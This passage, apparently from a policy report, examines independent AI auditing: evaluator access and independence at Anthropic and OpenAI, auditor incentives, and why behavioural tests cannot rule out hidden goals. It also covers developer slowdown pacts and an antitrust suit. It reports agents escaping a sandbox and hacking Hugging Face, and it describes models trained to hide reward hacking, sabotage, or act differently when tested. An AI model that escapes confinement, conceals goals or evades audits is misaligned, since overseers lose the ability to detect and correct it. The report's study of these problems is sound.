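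Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the November report with Anthropic's own safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR can publish that opinion, but Anthropic interprets its own policy. If the policy is part of the framework that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow, California's attorney general could sue over a breach, and no one else in these arrangements has a comparable power.

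### OpenAI's plans and its dismissals

OpenAI's arrangements were less settled in October. It had said outside assessors should have editorial independence, and it told Reuters it did not want to approve the full text of their reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors and was committed to placing them inside the company.

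In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI invited two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. METR took no payment for the work.

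OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that their decisions about what to write and redact were influenced by not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. In October, another outside review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, according to METR's *Updates*.

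In the same month, CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees. A spokesperson said they had broken company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account.

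Both explanations could be partly true. An employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission has talked to an evaluator and also mishandled confidential information. Neither side has published enough about what the employees shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed to show whether the company acted fairly.

Whoever is right, an employee who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if staff believe nobody will punish them for what they say. One measure under discussion in the talks that Reuters described would have company employees observe evaluators at work, which would make private conversations harder.

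### Five arrangements compared

The table shows the terms as they stood in October 2026.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor sees | What it may publish | Must anyone act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's laws | Developer | Developer | What the developer shows in a voluntary audit | A report with required contents | No, but an audit is relevant in a lawsuit |
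| White House accord | Developer | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exclusions | Its findings, after redactions in set categories | No duty announced |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Less than METR | No duty announced |
| OpenAI's plans | OpenAI | Not announced | Under negotiation | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | No duty announced |

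Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluators would be staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and that Anthropic would pay for their work directly. Another part of Accenture helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this. NPR described the evaluators' access as employee-like, but Anthropic said a month later that all its partnerships except METR's had more limited access. Under AB 1405, an auditor in Accenture's position would have to show that its sales work did not impair its objectivity.

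Anthropic treats direct payment as temporary. It said that the work was urgent, that no settled system for funding independent evaluation existed, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

### Developers that hire their own referees

In all five arrangements, the developer decides who examines it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview whether an auditor that publishes an unfavorable report would lose its customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, warns that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could begin to approve whatever they see, so he wants governments to license and oversee them.

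METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers, according to its own account. But it gets free use of the companies' models and needs access to unreleased ones. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledges that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

An evaluator can therefore depend on a developer without taking its money. The Italian study of municipal budgets found that auditors were more lenient when they could still be reappointed, and for METR, losing access to Anthropic or OpenAI would be similar to losing reappointment. The investigators' comments on the Hugging Face report suggest that concern about losing access has some influence, even if it hasn't stopped METR from publishing criticism.

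Developers can also affect which audits the public hears about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which the companies had no right to approve the final publication. However, any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR did not flag every case.

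The approval example shows how much information readers lose when developers can withdraw silently. Suppose half of all developers join such a study, the auditor catches 60% of the unsafe ones, and those it catches quietly withdraw. Readers who don't see a company in the report can't tell whether it withdrew or never joined, so the chance that its system is safe falls only from 70% to 59%. If the auditor had named the participants at the start, every later withdrawal would have revealed a bad result. Announcing an audit before it begins puts little burden on a safe developer and makes a missing result much more informative.

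### Pooled funding and insurance

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay assessors, so that developers no longer choose their own auditors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels the paper cites ($19 billion to $100 billion). An independent nonprofit would run the fund, rotate assessors after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalize companies that retaliate.

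The proposal resembles the reform in Gujarat but lacks its re-checks. The closest equivalent is the "auditor of auditors" that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could re-run a sample of tests, but it could not easily repeat an auditor's judgment about a company's safety culture. The companies would also finance the fund voluntarily, so they could stop if they disliked its choices.

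AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers mandatory liability insurance, because an insurer risks its own money on its assessment. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and the yearly chance of a full claim is 1% for a careful developer and 5% for a careless one. An insurer that mistakes the careless developer for a careful one undercharges it by about $40 million a year, whereas an auditor that makes the same mistake usually keeps its fee. The insurer therefore has enough reason to spend several million dollars on a thorough inspection.

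This incentive is weakest for the worst accidents. If an accident caused $100 billion of damage, the insurer in the example would still lose only $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry more about that accident than about a $1 billion one. Koivula and Tlaie, who favor insurance discounts for audited companies, note that AI risks are harder to insure than local ones such as car accidents because they may be systemic and global. Some insurers apparently don't want to cover them, since *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to resolve insurers' pending requests about excluding AI risks from their policies.

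A regulator would also learn less from insurance than from an audit, unless insurers had to share what they found. The price of a policy gives some indication of a developer's risk, but it combines the chance of an accident with the chance that a court will hold the developer liable.

### Too few people and too little time

Even an independent auditor needs enough staff. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. But it employs fewer than 50 people full time, according to CNBC. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

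The six people at Anthropic are more than a tenth of METR's staff. Sending a team of that size to each of the five AI developers that signed the White House accord (not counting Nvidia, which mainly makes chips) would take over 60% of METR's workforce. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but worsen the shortage of evaluators.

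The concern about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

Outside evaluators also have little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work as a result. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, indicates that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

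SecureBio's disclosure helps a regulator decide how much to rely on the result. A clean result after four days of testing should count for less than one after 20, and a developer that cuts the time short cannot fairly object to the discount.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, blames the rush on the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. In September, evaluators published a letter listing their own minimum conditions, including control over their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Small evaluators can hold out for better terms more easily if they all make the same demands, but the companies can still turn to a consulting firm that didn't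 sign.

More access doesn't solve every problem. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Auditors mainly need to talk to people, he argues, and a team needs a specialist for every role on the development side. But he worries that embedded auditors will befriend the staff and struggle to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

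Chiodo's two points are in tension, because auditors who talk to staff every day will get to know them. Rotating the auditors would limit these friendships but also reduce expertise somewhat. Rotation isn't enough by itself, because Gujarat's old audit system required it and the reports were still unreliable.

Edwards also expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavorable. Outsiders can't confirm this from the redacted text, so METR's right to object publicly matters a great deal. A regulator could also ask to read the full version in confidence.

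### State rules and federal rules

Developers say they would rather have one set of national rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but that California could help set the rules until there is one. OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day Newsom signed them, and Anthropic had backed them in August. Newsom has also called for national regulation.

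States have started to diverge. Connecticut has created a pilot that may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia is studying the idea, and Massachusetts is considering independent evaluations. A developer could have to pay for several audits of the same model, each with different criteria, and the few qualified evaluators would spend time repeating one another's work.

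To limit the duplication, SB 813 requires the agency to let auditors reuse reports prepared for similar rules, after checking for gaps. This saves money, but many existing certificates cover a company's general management or information security, so the agency will have to decide how much they show about a frontier model's risks.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. Unlike the five arrangements, the bill would make audits compulsory and send the results to someone with authority over the industry. AI Frontiers objects that developers would still typically choose and pay the IVO.

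## Claims that a model has no hidden goals

Even an independent auditor with full access to a developer's staff, records and models could not confirm that a model has no hidden goals. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training rather than writing goals into its code. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, and that testing sometimes doesn't reveal it. A model could therefore acquire a goal that nobody intended, and its developer could sincerely deny that the goal exists.

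### Why a clean test record is not enough

A behavioural test gives a model some inputs and records its outputs. Suppose two models pass every test. One has no hidden goal, while the other has the goal of copying itself to outside computers but acts on it only when nothing suggests a test. Their test records are identical, so a regulator can't use them to tell the models apart. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes this argument about any claim that a hidden property is absent.

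If a model misbehaves at random, 3,000 clean test conversations are good evidence that it does so less than once in 1,000. But even three million would not rule out a model that misbehaves only outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment. It also warns that more capable models get better at spotting the inconsistencies that reveal a test, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

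In the approval example, much depends on whether unsafe systems hide their faults. Suppose tests catch 90% of those that don't, catch none of those that do, and raise no false alarms.

| Unsafe systems that hide their faults | Unsafe systems caught | Gain from approving systems that pass, per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | +5.8 |
| 25% | 68% | +3.1 |
| 50% | 45% | +0.4 |
| 60% | 36% | −0.7 |
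| 100% | 0% | −5 |

The tests are useful if fewer than about 54% of unsafe systems hide their faults. Nobody knows the actual share, because a system that hides its faults successfully is never counted. If the harm from an unsafe approval is 400 instead of 40, tests must catch more than 94% of unsafe systems to justify approval, and these tests would fall short even if no system hid its faults.

### Fragile assurance

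Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if what the developer observed doesn't justify what it asserts. A fragile claim can still be true. "The model never deceived a user in our tests" may be a solid claim, while "the model is not deceptive" is fragile even if it rests on the same tests.

They divide claims according to the evidence that could support them:

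| Claim | Are behavioural tests enough? | Is evidence from inside the model necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within set bounds | Yes | No |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model is not deceptive | No | Yes |

One success is enough to prove that a model can do something. The table leaves out the opposite claim, that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which Barnett and Thiergart's paper examines. If a model fails some hacking exercises, a developer may conclude that it couldn't break into a bank. This assumes that the developer has thought of every way the model could break in, that the exercises test a skill the model would need, and that the model was trying. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify such assumptions when the danger is a criminal using the model, but see no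 clear way to justify them when the danger is the model acting on its own.

Seth and Sankarapu also compare the access to a model that each law or guideline's accepted evidence assumes with the access that outside evaluators can usually get. They call the shortfall the audit gap and measure it on a scale with five levels of access: a model's outputs, the developer's documents, partial access to the model's internal workings, full access to the model and its training data, and the privileged access that a state can demand.

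Their inventory covers 21 instruments, from binding laws to voluntary codes. A green rating means that evaluators already have enough access, amber that a special agreement could close the gap, and red that the access they need isn't available at scale. Sixteen instruments are amber. Three are red: SB 53, SB 1047 (which Newsom vetoed), and a group of articles in the EU's AI Act that includes its rules on human oversight. A United Nations resolution has no rating. The only instrument with any green is Singapore's AI Verify, which tests specific properties such as bias and robustness.

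These ratings rest partly on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their discussion refers to four red rows, but the inventory contains three.

The red rating for SB 53 is also debatable. According to the inventory, both SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act accept test results and documents as evidence, yet the Korean law is rated amber. Seth and Sankarapu rate SB 53 red because they think its reports implicitly require developers to show that their models have no hidden objectives. But a developer could describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, as SB 53 requires, and admit that it can't rule out hidden goals.

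The estimate of what evaluators can see is based on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, before METR's staff moved into Anthropic. Seth and Sankarapu tried other plausible ratings for the most doubtful cases and still found no instrument whose claims evaluators could check in full. That conclusion is more reliable than the individual colour ratings because it follows mainly from the argument about identical records.

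One proposal is to add evidence from inside the model, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a concept such as deception in the model's internal signals. In one study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But a probe has to learn from examples, and nobody has examples of a goal that has never been observed.

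The proposed pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can test on prepared cases, such as "the model refuses detailed help with making bioweapons". A claim that a model has no hidden goals would not qualify, so the pilot would not solve the problem that motivates it. Evaluators might still learn from it which internal evidence they can reproduce.

### Searching for a planted goal

In 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment to find out whether auditors could detect a hidden goal. Its researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, meaning getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted, and then to conceal this goal. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reported that four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three teams had a sample of the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.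 The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

All three teams with deeper access found the goal, and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. This fits the view that access matters, but four teams are too few to prove it. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without deeper access.

Human teams can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal signals and searching its training data were key to finding the goal. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the results.

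Reading a model's internal signals helped less in a larger test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

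With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many fragments of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read the model's internal signals did worse than the best chat-based ones. A tool meant to make the models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models falsely reported faults, which misled the investigator.

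The investigator's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents describing their behaviour, and 22.2% with the hardest group, which were trained on example conversations and with a method that penalised confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which group is more like future frontier models.

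The investigator was told to look for a planted behaviour, whereas a regulator doesn't know whether there is anything to find. An auditor who always suspected a hidden goal would never miss one, but couldn't tell which models had one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, therefore used five versions of an Anthropic model, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two without such training. A human auditor, with help from an AI agent, sorted all five correctly within two hours.

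The AI agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but this evidence was lost when results were averaged over about 2,100 conversations. The human auditor also missed that one saboteur wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic when researchers gave it the words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue. The auditor, a co-author of the paper, plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits.

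Anthropic had cited such audits in a report on sabotage as evidence that its models were unlikely to undermine the company. The experiment supports using audits as evidence about a model that does not try to avoid detection. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their sabotaging models to do so, and they leave models that hide their intentions or recognise tests to future work.

All these researchers planted the goals themselves, because otherwise they couldn't have known whether the auditors had found them. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own, since narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A goal that emerged during ordinary training might also have no document behind it for an auditor to search for.

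The bias could sometimes run the other way, because researchers often train their test models to hide their goals, while an accidental goal might be badly hidden. A method that misses planted goals deserves little trust, but even one that finds them may miss the goals regulators worry about.

### Proving which test a model took

A developer could also test one model and release another, or train its model on leaked test questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that prevents both. It uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted even from the machine's owner. The process has three steps:

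1. The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which can compress the model to fit the hardware. The enclave publishes a signed record linking the compressed version to the original.
2. The developer loads the model into a fresh enclave, and the auditor adds the test code and test data. Neither can see what the other has supplied. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement, called an attestation, in a public log. This contains the result and digital fingerprints of the model, the code and the data.
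3. When a customer uses the model, an enclave checks the model's fingerprint against the log. It then returns each answer with signed proof that it came from the audited model.

Any change to the model changes its fingerprint, so a regulator doesn't have to rely on the developer's word about which model the auditor tested. The regulator still has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, which was Amazon for the prototype.

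The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in compressed form. The audit cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics chip. Running the model on a general-purpose processor instead of a graphics chip multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave then roughly doubled it. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as five times, but when they wrote, an enclave could not span several of these chips, as the largest models require.

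Compression also matters because it changes the model. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. A regulator would have to decide whether an audit of the compressed version is good evidence about the uncompressed one.

An attestation proves which test ran on which model and what the result was, but not that the model is safe. Suppose the model that hides its goal of copying itself takes a safety test in an enclave. The enclave keeps the questions from the developer, but the model has to read them, so it can recognise a test and behave well. The developer would then receive a genuine certificate for a misleading result. In Seth and Sankarapu's terms, the system lets outsiders confirm the check but does nothing to narrow the gap between the test result and the claim.

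### What to do with a sincere claim

A developer may search for hidden goals, find none and sincerely tell the regulator that its model has none. The argument for ignoring this statement is that every developer would say the same, so it should not change the regulator's estimate of how likely hidden goals are. Believing such claims would also reward the wrong companies, because a developer that searched hard and admits it can't be sure would seem less safe than one that never searched and is certain.

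Regulators should weigh the evidence behind the claim separately from the claim itself. OpenAI found that models that scored better on one of its tests also tended to behave better in real use, even though some of them reasoned about being tested. This supports giving test results some weight for ordinary misbehaviour, but real use reveals only the misbehaviour that somebody notices. Even Barnett and Thiergart, who want much stricter rules, think developers should keep running tests whose assumptions they can't justify, because the results are informative. A regulator that ignored the results would give developers less reason to run the tests.

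The regulator can estimate how much weight a search deserves by testing the auditor. It could have another team prepare a mixture of clean models and models with planted goals, then count how many planted goals the auditor finds and how many clean models it wrongly flags. This would serve the same purpose as Gujarat's re-checks, but it would measure the auditor's accuracy on other models, because nobody can re-measure whether the developer's model has a hidden goal.

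Suppose the auditor catches 60% of the planted goals and flags no clean models. The regulator halves that figure to 30% because real goals may be harder to find than planted ones. A clean result then raises the chance that the system is safe from 70% to 77%, still short of the 80% needed for approval.

Barnett and Thiergart would go further and stop development when a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests. For high-risk systems, they want those assumptions to hold with very high probability. Their position makes most sense if a single mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible. But by their own account, nobody can currently justify the assumptions for systems that might act on their own, so the rule would stop careful developers along with careless ones.

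Restricting a model's use is often better than refusing approval, because the regulator doesn't have to believe the claim. Suppose restrictions lower the benefit of a safe system from 10 to 6 and the harm from an unsafe one from 40 to 10. If a system has a 70% chance of being safe, the expected gain per applicant is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 with restrictions, 0 with refusal and −5 with full approval.

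If full approval could cause 400 of harm and the same restrictions cut that to 100, the regulator would expect to lose about 26 per applicant, so it would have to set much tighter limits or refuse approval. Limits also don't work for models that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls how people run them.

The limits have to hold even if the model has a hidden goal. A rule that people or other AI systems must watch the model depends on their noticing misbehaviour, and that is becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's earlier *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with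 25 experts to examine how auditing, monitoring and investigating AI systems might become harder.

A regulator should therefore prefer limits that work even if nobody notices a problem, such as denying the model passwords, internet access or the ability to make payments. The limits should also cover the developer's own use, because a model with a hidden goal could do damage before its developer applies for approval. Anthropic, for example, uses its existing models to write research code, generate training data and assess new models, according to Treutlein and colleagues.

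Restrictions that last "until better methods exist" could become permanent if nobody defines what would count as better. Seth and Sankarapu say their position would be weaker if evaluators, using behavioural tests alone, routinely caught hidden objectives before release over two or three years. A regulator could set a similar condition in advance. For example, it could relax the limits once auditors reliably find goals in models that another team has trained to hide them, without wrongly flagging many models that have none. Developers would then know which research could earn them wider approval, and the regulator could tighten the condition if models became better at hiding their goals.

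## Promises between rival developers to slow down

A regulator that doubts a developer can limit what the developer's model is allowed to do. A rival developer can only choose its own pace, and that choice depends on whether it believes what the others say about theirs.

A developer that sincerely means to slow down may race anyway if it expects its rivals to disbelieve its promise and race themselves. Disbelief can't do this kind of damage in licensing, because a regulator's opinion of a system doesn't change whether it is safe.

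### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to slow down or race, without seeing what the other does. The table shows one developer's payoffs.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Two rival developers do best if both slow down, because both have time to make their systems safe and neither loses customers to the other. If only one slows down, the other wins customers but runs a greater risk of a disaster. The one that slowed down loses customers and could still be harmed by its rival's system.

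If *p* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing is better only if *p* is greater than 2/3. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) derives a general formula for this threshold in a model of conflict between two groups, and the formula gives 2/3 for these payoffs.

Two developers that both want to slow down can still end up racing if each doubts that the other will slow. In an example where each gets 4 if both slow and 2 if both race, a developer that slows alone gets 0 and its rival gets 3. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will slow, each expects 2.4 from slowing and 2.6 from racing, so both race and get 2 instead of 4.

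### Why a rival's promise proves little

The developers could promise each other to slow down. The game theorist Robert Aumann explained in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) why such promises may not help. A developer that plans to race gets 3 if its rival slows down and 2 if its rival races. Like a sincere developer, it wants its rival to slow down, so it will make the same promise. The promise therefore should not change the rival's estimate of how likely the developer is to slow down.

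According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, the investor Michael Burry called AI companies' appeals for a slower pace self-serving in September 2026, arguing that slowing development benefits the companies already in front.

Some promises still have value despite Aumann's argument. If a developer expects its rival to believe its promise, it gets 4 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it, so it has no reason to cheat. It races only if it fears that the rival will race.

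A small obstacle to lying can therefore be enough. Suppose again that 60% of developers plan to slow down and all of them promise to. If a quarter of those that plan to race won't make the promise, perhaps because their own staff would expose them, a rival that makes it has about a 67% chance of slowing down, up from 60%.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite a 2004 model of arms races by Baliga and Sjöström, in which cheap talk brings the chance of a race close to zero if states that would arm regardless are very rare. Talk helps most when almost everyone prefers mutual restraint and fear is the main obstacle to it.

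### When no amount of trust is enough

Now suppose that a developer gets 5 from racing while its rival slows down. It then does better by racing even if it is certain the rival will slow down. It also does better by racing if the rival races, getting 2 instead of 0. Two self-interested developers will therefore both race, however much they trust each other.

A check backed by a penalty can change the developers' choice. The table shows how sure a developer must be that its rival will slow down before it should slow down too. It assumes that both have promised to slow down and that either would be penalized for racing.

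| Expected penalty | If racing against a slower rival pays 3 | If it pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | No certainty is enough |
| 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |

If the expected penalty for breaking the promise is 2, slowing is at least as good for a developer as racing, whatever its rival does, so it no longer needs to trust the rival. If the check catches only one breach in four, the penalty has to be 8 to keep the expected penalty at 2. That is twice what a developer earns when both slow.

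Much of the argument about a slowdown is over which game, in the game-theory sense, the developers are playing. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which implies a very large reward for racing against a slower rival. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, compares that view with a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. When the model's payoff for racing against a slower rival is 3, both sides would rather pause, but each fears being the only one to do so. When the payoff is 5, both race. A larger advantage for the winner makes any agreement harder to reach.

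The danger of racing gives developers a reason to slow down. In July's Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped, and hundreds of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. A developer that shares this fear will find racing less attractive even when its rival slows, because its own agents might cause the takeover. Sharing evidence about accidents could therefore do more to bring about a slowdown than another promise, since it can lower the reward for racing from 5 towards 3.

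### What the developers promised in September 2026

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training.

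Amodei called the first of his three steps the key to making any promise about pace verifiable. He wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he thought regulating all US frontier companies would work best because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

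OpenAI's Sam Altman backed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace on the day the essay appeared. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

Altman gave more detail two days later, in remarks that Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes at length. He said OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument that a step is safe, before each large training run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Older safety policies, he said, had focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to developing them. He said pacing means accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible.

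A rival can check whether OpenAI has written a safety case, if someone is allowed to look, but a promise to go "slower than otherwise possible" is much harder to check. Like a carbon credit, it depends on a comparison with something nobody can observe. A company could make the promise, develop its models as fast as it already planned to, and claim that it would otherwise have gone faster.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. This definition would be easier to use because evaluators could catch a company that trained such a model before the agreed date, if everyone had agreed on how to measure capability.

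Even so, checking these promises requires inspectors on site. According to the New Indian Express piece, the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because, unlike atmospheric tests, they could not be detected from a distance. Later arms agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Britain has proposed an international compact with independent checks, but the inspectors would face the same difficulty unless governments let them into companies and data centres.

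Evaluators can tell each developer whether the other is slowing. If the payoff from racing against a slower rival is 3, this information may be enough for two sincere developers, because each can slow once it is sufficiently confident that the other is slowing. If the payoff is 5, the reports must be backed by a penalty. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision on this ground.

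Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants companies to be required to fix the faults that testers find.

Musk has proposed that American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a strong reason to look for them. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, so each would have to provide evidence that others could check. Developers will also be reluctant to show competitors their best unreleased models.

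### Would a promise be legal?

A promise that rivals can rely on looks a lot like an agreement not to compete. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the conduct (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

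The complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, not on leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. It doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake.

Amodei had written that rivals would need a waiver, a narrow exemption from antitrust law, for some safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane of OpenAI said his company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent. On that reasoning, a company that asks whether a safety agreement is lawful creates evidence against itself. According to a Wired report cited in Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la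 IA termine* (2026), OpenAI had also asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would break the law.

The plaintiffs treat the promises as strong evidence of an agreement, but Altman's statement can also be read as describing what OpenAI would do by itself, and US courts generally require more than similar behaviour by competitors before they infer an agreement. Lehane's talks are better evidence of contact, but they seem to have concerned cooperation on safety, not a broader deal to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. If the companies have promised nothing definite, the suit is weaker and each company has less reason to believe the others.

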